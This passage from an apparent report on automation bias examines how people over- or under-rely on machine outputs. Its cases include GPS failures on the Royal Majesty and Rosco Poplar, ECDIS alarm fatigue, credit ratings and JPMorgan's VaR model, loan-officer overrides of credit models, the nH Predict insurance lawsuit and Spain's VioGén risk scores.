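The ship had a second receiver, for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land. After the grounding, this receiver showed the ship's true position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the GPS error was growing by half a mile an hour and would already have reached about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers. The second officer said that he treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, but to use it that way he needed to know that the GPS had failed.

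The depth sounder might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. Its alarm normally sounded when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. The crew set the alarm to zero in harbour, because otherwise it would sound continuously, and nobody had set it back.

At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the entrance buoy. Radar does not show which buoy it has detected, and the glare of the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy himself. He told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy and that he had detected it on radar, but did not say that he had been unable to see it. His mistake was the most excusable, because the echo looked like independent confirmation.

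The second officer, who took over at 20:00, had much better evidence that something was wrong. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lanes and not usually visible from there. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He had also reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, so it did not show the island. He never found the next buoy, but when the master asked, he said he had seen it. He explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy.

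The master had asked about the buoys to check that the ship was on course, but the second officer's answer was based on the GPS. The positions on the paper chart and the map on the radar screen also relied on the GPS, so the master had in effect checked the GPS against itself three times. He left the bridge at about 22:10. A few minutes later a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and again the second officer did nothing. At 22:20 the ship suddenly veered and leaned over. The master ran back, switched on the second radar, set to a 12-mile range, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The ship grounded before the helmsman could turn it.

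The NTSB said the officers were "sailing the map display". The second officer's response to the lights looks like what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, while missing the letters on the receiver was closer to the weak kind.

### Three receivers, one position

A cross-check works only if its sources can fail separately. Suppose two receivers each give a false position on one voyage in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong on only one voyage in a million, and even then they will rarely show the same wrong place. But if two screens use the same receiver, both will be wrong on one voyage in 1,000, and they will always agree. Adding more screens would make officers more confident without making the position more reliable.

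A similar incident occurred on the Great Barrier Reef 27 years after the *Royal Majesty* ran aground. On 4 May 2022 the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar*, 225 metres long, passed less than 200 metres from Bond Reef, where ships normally keep about 1,500 metres away. The pilot directing it had guided ships through Hydrographers Passage 1,684 times. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the pilot and crew had relied solely on GPS (*Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland*, 2024).

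The ship had three GPS receivers, but a switch sent the position from only one of them to all the navigation equipment. This included two electronic chart displays (ECDIS), a type that became mandatory on almost all ships by 2018. Some time after 02:17, the selected receiver began to give false positions, probably because of an antenna fault. Its estimate of its own accuracy had frozen at a good value, so no alarm sounded. The screens showed the ship on its planned course. The pilot chose headings that kept the false position on that course, and so steered the ship towards the reef.

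The people involved had six sources that seemed to show where the ship was:

| Source | Where its position came from | Could it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Two ECDIS screens | The faulty receiver | No |
| The pilot's own portable unit | The faulty receiver, through the ship's data plug | No |
| The second mate's cross-check | Measurements made on the ECDIS | No |
| The traffic centre on shore | The ship's automatic broadcast of its GPS position | No |
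| Radar echoes | The radar's own measurements | Yes |
| A navigation light on a reef ahead | The pilot's eyes | Yes |

The pilot's portable unit had its own GPS receiver, and he believed that he was using it. But when he plugged the unit into the ship's equipment, it used the ship's position by default, and he did not know about the setting that changed this. The second mate's cross-check at 03:01 was circular because he read the distance and direction of the light from the ECDIS, which had calculated them from the false position. Working back from the light could only give him that position again. He should have measured the distance and direction by radar or by eye.

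The radar had shown signs of the error since at least 02:34. Another ship, six miles ahead at the start, appeared on the screen twice, once as a radar echo and once at the position it was broadcasting. The two marks should have coincided, but they were drifting apart. The second mate had spent the previous 15 minutes typing the route into that radar. He and the master then discussed a difference between two heading displays for 20 minutes without telling the pilot. The master saw a flashing white light move until it was almost dead ahead. He did not know the area, assumed the light was not the beacon on Bond Reef, and did not ask.

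The navigation light that saved the ship shows white to ships in safe water and red to ships in danger. According to the ATSB's reconstruction, the ship entered the red sector at about 02:56. The pilot noticed the colour at 03:11 and ordered a turn. A minute later the receiver lost its position altogether, alarms sounded, and when the position came back, it had jumped 0.92 miles to the east.

The jump set off a grounding alert at the traffic centre on shore. The operator took it for a software error and did not contact the ship until 03:36. The delay made no difference, because the ship had already turned away. The operator had doubted a true position that looked strange, which was the opposite of the pilot's mistake in trusting a false one that looked normal.

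### False signals in the Red Sea

A loose cable or a bad antenna affects one receiver. *Jamming* drowns out satellite signals over a wide area, and *spoofing* replaces them with false ones, which can cause the same error in every receiver on a ship. A pilot's unit with its own GPS would have exposed the fault at Bond Reef, but if the signals had been spoofed, it might have shown the same wrong position as the ship's display.

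The best-known recent case is the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. The day before, according to gCaptain, the UK's maritime trade office had received several matching reports of GPS interference in the Red Sea, with disruptions lasting for hours. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's broadcast position jumped around before the grounding, at one point to about 80 kilometres inland. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the tracking company Windward concluded that spoofing had probably caused the accident.

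That conclusion comes from companies that sell tracking data and analysis, not from an accident investigator. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the ship's operator has not confirmed it, and the shipowners' association BIMCO says only that a ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. Broadcast positions show interference, but not what the officers believed or why they steered where they did. An officer would be very unlikely to trust a display that put the ship in the desert. A false position that drifts slowly away from the true one, as on the *Royal Majesty*, is much more likely to go unnoticed. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the ship's own recordings, like those the ATSB used to reconstruct the track at Bond Reef.

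Interference is well documented. MSCIO's *Atalanta Weekly Report 17 Oct 23 Oct* (2025), from a European naval centre that advises merchant ships, recorded disruption near Port Sudan on 18 October that lasted for hours and affected several systems. A month earlier, when few ships were reporting problems, MSCIO's *Atalanta Weekly Report 05 Sep 11 Sep* (2025) advised masters not to trust the low numbers. This was sound advice, because a false signal is just as dangerous after a quiet month, when people are less watchful.

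### Alarms that crews switch off

The depth alarm on the *Royal Majesty* was useless because someone had set it to zero to stop it sounding in harbour. In 2018 the Danish and British marine accident investigators, DMAIB and MAIB, began studying how common such habits were. Researchers interviewed 155 ECDIS users and observed voyages on 31 ships in European waters, according to MAIB.

Users agreed unanimously that seeing the ship's position in real time made navigation safer, but they thought much less of the warnings. In a statement on DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS* (2021), the heads of the two agencies wrote that a high rate of false alarms had eroded confidence, and that most operators disabled the alarms or ignored the alerts. The full study, DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, describes crews who muted alarms where the system allowed it and otherwise physically disabled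 the sounder. It also quotes a 2019 survey in which 45 per cent of all respondents, and 60 per cent of third officers, agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them.

Ignoring most of these alarms can be reasonable. Suppose an officer hears 20 alarms in a four-hour watch, and one watch in 100 brings a real danger. Then only about one alarm in 2,000 matters. Investigating each one for half a minute would take ten minutes of every watch, often in narrow waters where the officer should be looking out of the window. But an officer who stops investigating will also ignore the alarm that matters, which is underreliance. Switching the alarm off can also cause omission errors, because the next officer on watch may not know it is off and may take the silence to mean that the water is deep enough.

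The study found that alarms were most frequent in confined waters, where crews were already paying close attention. They were rarer on the open sea and along the coast, where a single officer may be bored and a warning would be more useful. Yet accident investigations showed that crews had disabled or ignored alarms there too, which the study described as "difficult to understand". One possible reason is that changing the settings was complicated, and some users feared they would be unable to restore them. An officer who had silenced an alarm for the harbour might then leave it off.

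Accidents have involved both missed warnings and false alarms. West P&I's *The use of ECDIS alarms* describes an officer who was busy avoiding another ship and missed a visual warning on the chart display. The audible alarm that should have accompanied it had been disconnected. DCN reported that Australian investigators found that false alarms and errors in planning the voyage contributed to the 2021 grounding of the cargo ship *Trinity Bay* on the Great Barrier Reef.

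Pilots face the same problem with terrain warnings, but they have far less time. A modern warning system compares the aircraft's position, usually from GPS, with a stored map of the ground. If the position is false, the system may warn of a mountain when the aircraft is over open sea, or fail to warn of a real one. Pilots learn to climb first and look for the cause later. Climbing makes sense even if nearly all the warnings are false. If hitting the ground is 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, a crew should still climb when only one warning in 50,000 is real. But after five false warnings in a month, a crew may hesitate at the sixth and lose the few seconds it has to react.

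### More automation or more work for people?

In its annual report of July 2025, MAIB called for a radical rethink of what human watchkeepers do. Its chief inspector, Andrew Moll, wrote that "humans do not make good monitors" and will find other things to do if bored, according to Riviera (2025). He added that people can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them of danger. MAIB has often found that crews had switched off the bridge watch alarm, which alerts others on board if the officer on watch stops responding.

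Moll based his argument on several collisions, including the *Solong*'s with an anchored tanker in the North Sea in March 2025. These collisions are evidence that people keep watch poorly, but not that they trust false positions. He said that MAIB would investigate further why people are reluctant to use warnings. The 2021 study, whose accompanying statement he had signed, already explains much of this reluctance, as many of the warnings are false.

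Some people in the industry want machines to do more of the watchkeeping. Laursen (2026), in *Tech Talk*, says it is time to consider "digital watchkeepers", and Freight News' *Call for AI solution to prevent vessel collisions* reports calls to make such technology compulsory. The idea is older than the current technology. The manual for the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot warned that a navigator might lose interest in watching a system that never failed, and suggested automating the supervision as the next step.

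The NTSB thought the person must keep the main responsibility for navigation and should use landmarks, depths and more than one source of position. DMAIB also doubted that ships were ready for more automation, because current systems and charts still depend heavily on people for safety. But it found that officers were losing the skills they would need to take over if the system failed. Many also saw little point in checking positions by hand, because the checks rarely found an error.

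More human work or more automation helps catch a wrong position only if it brings in separate evidence, as the *Royal Majesty* shows. Its officers plotted positions on paper every hour, but they copied them from the GPS. Its autopilot checked the GPS automatically, but it used the same compass and speed log as the GPS receiver.

A machine is well suited to comparing position sources continuously. Both of the *Royal Majesty*'s receivers sent their positions to the autopilot, which could have compared them if STN Atlas had designed it to. Near Bermuda, the two positions normally differed by up to a mile, so an alarm limit of 200 metres would have caused constant false alarms. A limit of two miles would have avoided most of these. Because the ship drifted off course by half a mile an hour, that limit would still have caught the drift in about four hours, more than a day before the grounding.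 A two-mile limit would not have helped at Bond Reef, because the ship there almost hit the reef with a position error of less than one mile.

Radar can provide a closer check. Many officers in the DMAIB study liked to lay the radar picture over the electronic chart, because if the position is wrong, the radar echoes of the coast do not line up with the charted coast. This check takes only a glance and does not depend on satellites. Some port inspectors did not accept it, however, and wanted to see positions plotted by hand. Hand plots are easier to audit, but they may be worthless, as the second mate's circular check showed.

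People are more useful when they have something specific to look for than when they are told to monitor a screen. If someone on the *Rosco Poplar* had been required to call out the colour of the light ahead every five minutes, the pilot would have heard "red" by about 03:01, ten minutes before he noticed the colour himself.

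## Who decides when banks, investors and insurers rely on scores and models?

In finance and insurance, regulations, risk limits and staff targets often determine in advance how much weight a machine's recommendation gets, so the person who signs off on a decision may follow the recommendation without believing it. For example, a fund manager who distrusts a credit rating may still have to act on it because the fund's rules require it.

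### Ratings written into the rules

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down. Committees of analysts at agencies such as Standard & Poor's produce ratings with the help of models. But an investor who sees only the letter grade knows as little about the reasoning behind it as a caseworker who sees only a score.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, many rules required banks and investors to act on these opinions. Basel II, the international standard for bank capital agreed in 2004, tied the financial cushion a bank needed to its borrowers' ratings. Under the standard's simplest method, a bank needed £1.6 million of capital for a £100 million loan to a company rated AA−, but £4 million if the company was rated A+, one step lower. That one-step downgrade raised the requirement even if the bank's own analysts had found nothing new. Many investment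 funds' contracts with clients allowed them to hold only bonds rated BBB− or better. If an agency lowered a bond to BB+, every manager with such a contract had to sell it.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, calls such sudden consequences "cliff effects". Its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) attributed them, and the herding that goes with them, to rating thresholds in laws, regulations and market practices. According to an FSB press release (2010), regulators had also given ratings an official "seal of approval" by using them in their rules, which contributed to a slower decline in the ability of banks and investors to assess credit themselves, a form of deskilling that affects whole institutions.

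The FSB's principles asked authorities to remove ratings from their rules wherever possible, and to expect banks and investors to make their own credit assessments. The FSB can't make law, so the effect depended on each country. The United States had already told its federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, in the Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010. The later Basel standards still let banks elsewhere use ratings to calculate their capital requirements, but also require them to do their own checks on borrowers. Removing ratings from a rule lets managers disagree with them but doesn't provide the staff to judge whether they should, so a small pension fund with two analysts and 600 bonds will probably keep following the rating agencies.

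### A limit on a number

Banks also use models to limit how much risk their own traders take. *Value at risk*, or VaR, is a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio will exceed only rarely. For a trading desk, a one-day 95 per cent VaR of £10 million is a forecast that the desk will lose more than £10 million on one trading day in 20. VaR doesn't show how large those losses will be, but it reduces thousands of positions to one number that a manager can cap.

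In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio that was supposed to stay within several such caps. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, also traded derivatives whose value depended on how likely companies were to default. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the "London Whale". According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio tripled in the first quarter of 2012 to a net size of $157 billion, and the office exceeded its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times in four months.

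Managers, risk staff and traders all received reports of these breaches. The Senate report, quoted in Common Dreams (2013), describes the breaches as "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit". Traders, risk staff and analysts also disputed the risk measurements. After analysts concluded that the existing VaR model overstated the risk, the office hurriedly adopted a new one in late January 2012, while it was over its limit. The new model cut the measured VaR by half, which ended the breach and made room for more trading without making the portfolio any safer.

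The new model was also faulty. A JPMorgan management task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on a chain of spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, this gives 4.8 per cent instead of 9.5. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR. The bank went back to the old model in May 2012.

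These managers distrusted one model and trusted another, and both views let the trading continue, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. Common Dreams describes the new model as part of a cover-up. The Senate passage is also consistent with analysts sincerely thinking that the old model was too cautious. A better model and a merely convenient one can both lower the VaR, so nobody can tell them apart from the VaR alone. If a new model halves the VaR of an unchanged portfolio, a bank can halve the limit too until the new model has a track record. Traders then can't take more risk because of the change, and have no reason to prefer one model over the other.

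The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* raises the concern that a change in how the bank reported value at risk may have left the public without adequate information about the bank's risks. Outside investors relied on the same figure as the managers but did not know the portfolio behind it.

### What loan officers add to a credit score

A loan officer usually has more freedom than a fund manager with a rating threshold, but using that freedom can take effort. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that supply goods on credit and receive a score and a recommended credit line for each customer from a neural network. Most of the lenders they spoke to needed the machine's report as documentation to approve credit. Some had to follow its recommendation exactly, while others could depart from it only a little or with a senior manager's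 approval. Such reliance also matters in law because the EU's highest court held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

In December 2018 the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider that raised or lowered the recommended credit line. Moving the slider also changed the report, so lenders could depart from the machine's recommendation and still have the right paperwork. Lenders with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, which suggests they were mostly looking for customers the model had undervalued.

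Over the next two months, these lenders had a 13 per cent larger reduction in payment defaults than the others. "Default" here means that a customer who was up to date one month was as much as 30 days late the next, which is much milder than bankruptcy. The reduction came mainly from private companies with no public accounts and no presence on social media. For other private companies and for listed ones, the slider made no detectable difference. It made payment worse among customers whom several lenders were competing for, but lenders with the slider also had a 68 per cent larger increase in orders. They may have knowingly accepted later payment in return for sales, a trade-off that a model trained only to predict late payment would not account for.

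Lenders without the slider could still depart from the recommendation to some degree, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Two months is also a short time to judge credit. Costello and colleagues chose their subgroups based on earlier theory but did not register them in advance, so the result for obscure companies needs repeating.

People appear to do worse when they compete with the machine than when they adjust its output. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied 140,000 car-loan applications that a lender had randomly assigned to human or machine underwriters. The loans underwritten by machine earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower incidence of default than those underwritten by people. According to the published abstract, people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones.

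People can still be most useful on some hard cases, depending on why the case is hard. A complex application favours the machine because there are many facts to combine, but an obscure borrower favours a person who can telephone and ask for the facts the machine lacks.

A lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang has tried all the arrangements in turn. Loan officers decided from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Then the lender brought officers back, partly because it wanted to reach small businesses about which the data revealed less. An officer now sees the model's recommendation, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, and makes the final decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, compared the terms of 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 with the terms that the model had recommended:

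| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The officers lent more, for longer and more cheaply. On an average loan, their changes added profit equal to 0.209 per cent of the amount lent, but they reduced the profit on about 43 per cent of the loans. The changes added more profit when the officers' notes recorded information that was not easily available to the model, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments. They added less when the borrower came from the officer's home town, when the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues, and during the busiest hours of the day.

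Even the small average gain is uncertain, because nobody knows what would have happened under the model's terms. Liu (2026), in a conference discussion that shares the study's title, *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects most strongly to the assumption that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the model's terms. Suppose the model proposes 120,000 yuan, the officer lends 160,000, and the borrower defaults because of the larger repayments. The calculation assumes that the smaller loan would have defaulted too, so it attributes to the officer only part of the loss that her decision caused. The lender also had too few defaults for Chen and colleagues to test the effect on defaults directly.

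In July 2024 the lender began explicitly judging loan officers on the quality of their loans as well as the quantity. Afterwards, the officers' private information added more value and their conflicts of interest did less damage, but their distrust of the model and fatigue did more damage. Making officers answerable for results therefore improved some overrides and worsened others.

Human review also found hidden risk at LendingClub, an American lender that randomly selects some borrowers for verification. According to *Second Opinions*, reviewers charged higher interest than the algorithm charged borrowers with identical profiles, and their increases predicted defaults that the algorithm had missed. Yet *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or systematically favour people who are already advantaged. Both findings can be true, since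 reviewers can be right about risk on average and still be lenient with the wrong people. What a lender asks of its officers may also matter. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, which he discusses in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

A person with the final say can also make customers more likely to follow a recommendation without improving it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a large European savings bank gave some customers investment advice from an AI alone and others advice from an AI and a banker who had the final say. The banker did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it, especially on riskier investments. An expectation of better advice did not explain this difference. Customers benefited because the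 advice was sound, but a banker's involvement could presumably make bad advice more persuasive too.

### A one per cent target

An employer can leave a decision to its staff and still penalise them for departing from the machine's forecast. This is central to a dispute over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to the American insurer UnitedHealth. The tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

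Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run alternative to the federal health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and a second family sued in November 2023 and want to represent other members.

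The newsletter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* cites an investigation by the news site STAT that found employees were under pressure to use the tool to cut costs.

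For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an employee's average, someone with 50 patients and a projected total of 1,000 days could add only ten days in all. One patient with an infected wound could use up all ten, and any further extension would have to be offset by a shorter stay for someone else. The employee could still recommend a longer stay when she thought it necessary, but only at a growing risk to her job.

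The insurer denies that the tool determines coverage. In CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, a naviHealth spokesman said that nH Predict is "a guide" to the care a patient may need, that coverage decisions rest on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. Even if coverage is decided this way, the complaint could still be right about the outcome. If staff must stay close to a prediction, they can apply the official criteria to each patient and still arrive at nearly the same number of days.

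The lawsuit's best-known figure, a 90 per cent error rate, is the share of denials that were reversed after patients appealed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If 200 out of 100,000 people with denials appeal and 180 succeed, the rate is 90 per cent, but nobody has reviewed the other 99,800 cases. The true error rate could be far lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. It could also be high, if most patients were too ill to object. An independent review of a random sample of unchallenged denials would be better evidence than either side's figures. The reversals still raise a doubt about the first decision, because a reviewer whose denials are nearly all reversed on appeal probably had less information or less freedom than the second reviewer.

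Other insurers face similar allegations. Humana, which also used nH Predict, is defending a lawsuit. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to a complaint against Cigna, a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

As of the latest filings, no court had decided whether nH Predict replaced the judgment of doctors. The judge dismissed part of the Minnesota case. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the remaining claims depend on the insurer's own plan documents, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The families therefore have to show that those staff and physicians did not really make the decisions, but they don't have to prove that the tool is inaccurate.

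UnitedHealth holds most of the evidence for that. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The company later got until 29 April because some of the records went back nearly nine years (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). The court gave the families until 14 September to name experts in support of a class action (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing over whether the insurer could add a new defence about its premiums (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The case is unresolved, but California already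 requires a doctor or other qualified professional to make many such denials.

### Effective challenge

American bank supervisors try to place control earlier, with people who can question the model itself. The current rules are in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that much writing on the subject still cites. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

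The guidance calls for *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to criticise it, and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on the criticism. A junior analyst who finds a wrong formula but reports to the head of the trading desk may have only the expertise. These requirements resemble the conditions for meaningful control of a single decision, but they apply to a model that may affect a million decisions. A challenger who finds out why one borrower's score was wrong can help every similar borrower, which a loan officer can't do by overriding that score.

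JPMorgan's losses are a reason for caution. The bank adopted its new VaR model nine months after the 2011 guidance had called for effective challenge. Its own reviewers approved the model, and its task force later found that their review had not been rigorous enough. Under the 2026 text, a bank can still use an unvalidated model for an urgent business need, provided it gives more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on its use. This exception is reasonable when markets change suddenly, but traders who are over their limit will also consider their need urgent.

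The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It excludes generative AI and *agentic* AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are new and changing fast. For now, a bank's general risk controls are supposed to cover them. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information about such models, according to KPMG (2026). The guidance therefore covers a credit score from a conventional statistical model but not a chatbot's summary of the same applicant, even if the loan officer reads only the summary.

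### When many firms use similar models

Rating thresholds made many investors sell at once because they were all following the same ratings. Similar risk models could have the same effect without a rule tied to ratings. Suppose ten funds each hold £1 billion of the same bonds, and each has a VaR of £10 million, exactly at its limit. If price swings then double, each fund's model doubles its VaR to £20 million. To get back within the limit, each manager has to sell half of her bonds, so £5 billion of bonds reach the market together. The sales push prices down and make them swing more, which raises the measured risk again. A manager who thinks the panic is overdone can't act on that view without breaking her limit.

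If the funds used different models, some would reach their limits later than others, and a few might be able to buy. A slightly less accurate model can therefore help the market as a whole if it is wrong at different times from the others, but a single fund has little reason to choose it.

In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board listed market correlation as one of the ways AI could threaten financial stability. It argued that if many firms use the same models and data, their trading, lending and pricing may move together and make a crisis worse. The Board was describing a potential weakness rather than something that had already happened.

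A survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in the same month gives some idea of how far the conditions for this exist in Britain. Three-quarters of the firms that responded already used AI. About a third of the uses came from outside suppliers, and the top three model suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of all those that firms named. Firms reported that 55 per cent of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous, so a person could still intervene in nearly all cases. The survey did not measure how often anyone did. A person who intervened at one firm would also not learn by doing so that a hundred other firms had received the same recommendation.

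The American guidance covers part of this problem. It advises a bank to consider whether several of its models depend on the same assumptions, data or methods, so that one fault could affect them all. It also advises banks to test models that they buy, though it acknowledges that a supplier may not reveal the code or the data. But each bank can examine only its own models. The staff who challenge a purchased credit model could find it sound, well documented and suitable for the bank's customers without knowing that most of the bank's competitors have bought the same one. A supervisor could find out by asking all the banks.

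## How often do officials depart from a risk score in public services?

Someone who needs police protection, help finding work or release from custody usually deals with a single office, whereas a borrower turned down by one bank can try another. If that office uses a risk score, the official who reads it may be the only person who can correct it. Clerks in Polish job centres changed fewer than one score in 100, while child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania disagreed with about one in three.

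### Thirty-five questions

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will suffer it again. According to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol that now governs the system, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women by January 2025, which works out to an average of between eight and nine per woman.

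An officer interviews the woman, gathers any other available information and fills in a form. The ministry's manual for the previous version, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), lists 35 indicators. Six concern the violence so far, 17 the aggressor, five the woman's own vulnerability and three her children. The last four are aggravating circumstances, such as her belief that the aggressor could kill her. In that version, the software weighted the answers and rated the risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. A second formula, developed by the ministry from a study of past homicides, checked cases rated medium or below for signs of lethal danger and could raise their rating. The officer could then raise the rating further if she had information that justified it, but could not lower it.

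A woman's risk level determines how much protection she gets. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried in The Star, reports that women with low scores mainly receive follow-up calls. Those with higher scores get patrols near their homes, and those at extreme risk get round-the-clock surveillance. A rating that is too low also delays the next chance to correct it, because the level determines how soon police must reassess the case. Under the 2019 rules, as listed by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, police had to reassess within 60 days for a low rating, 30 days for medium, seven days for high and 72 hours for extreme.

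### What the 95 per cent includes

Spanish officials told the Times that officers accept the VioGén risk score about 95 per cent of the time. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which uses VioGén as a case study, calls this automation bias. The acceptance rate alone can't establish that, but the paper also cites evidence that officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs.

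The one-way rule makes the 95 per cent figure even harder to interpret, because it includes cases where officers thought a high score was exaggerated but had to accept it. At the time of the investigation, 83 per cent of active cases had a negligible or low rating. If officers changed only these ratings, they raised about 6 per cent of them.

Officers also supply the answers that the software scores. An officer who senses danger can ask more questions and find more indicators to mark as present. The score then rises without an override, so nobody counts her judgment as a departure. If she is in a hurry, the score and her own impression are both based on the same limited account, so she has little reason to doubt the score.

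This may have happened to Lobna Hemid, who reported her husband to police near Madrid in January 2022 after he beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. Police noted in their report that she was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. The software rated her at low risk, the officers accepted the rating, and a court released her husband the next day. Neighbours who had heard her screams told the Times that the police never interviewed them. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. The police had 60 days to reassess her risk, so they may not yet have done so.

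According to the ministry's manual, a victim must feel she has all the time she needs. Under the newer protocol, officers should check her account against witnesses, relatives and documents, and mark as few answers as possible "not known". If an officer had spoken to the neighbours, Hemid might have received a higher score without anyone overriding the score. But a police union says that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women.

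Raising a score also gives the police more work. Suppose an officer looks after 100 women, all rated low. Under the 2019 intervals, she has to make at least 50 reassessments every 30 days. If she raises ten of the women to high, those ten need about 43 reassessments, and her total rises to about 88, not counting any extra patrols.

The police as a whole use the score to ration protection. About 14 per cent of the women with a low rating later reported new harm. If better protection would prevent an attack, and an attack is even ten times as bad as the cost of that protection, raising every low rating would be worthwhile. But a commander in Seville, whose province gets about 20 new cases a day, told the Times that protecting every victim would be impossible. An officer who raises one woman's score may therefore take a patrol away from another woman, and the officer can't tell from her desk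 which of them needs it more.

The score also affects court decisions. In 2016 the police rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible, although her husband had punched and choked her. A judge then refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's clean record. About a month later, her husband killed her. Her family won a verdict against the state in 2020. The judge was supposed to be a second check on the police, but because he relied on their score, his review was only partly independent.

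The women can rarely act as a check, because a woman who doesn't know that her answers are used to calculate a score has no reason to ask whether the officer recorded them correctly. Those the Times interviewed seldom knew that an algorithm had played a part in their cases, which the EDPS notes is a general problem with automated decisions.

### Deaths after low ratings

Between 2007 and 2024, partners or former partners killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry would not disclose their scores, but The Times found the scores of 98 murdered women in judicial reports from 2010 to 2022. Of these 98 women, 55 (56 per cent) had been rated at negligible or low risk.

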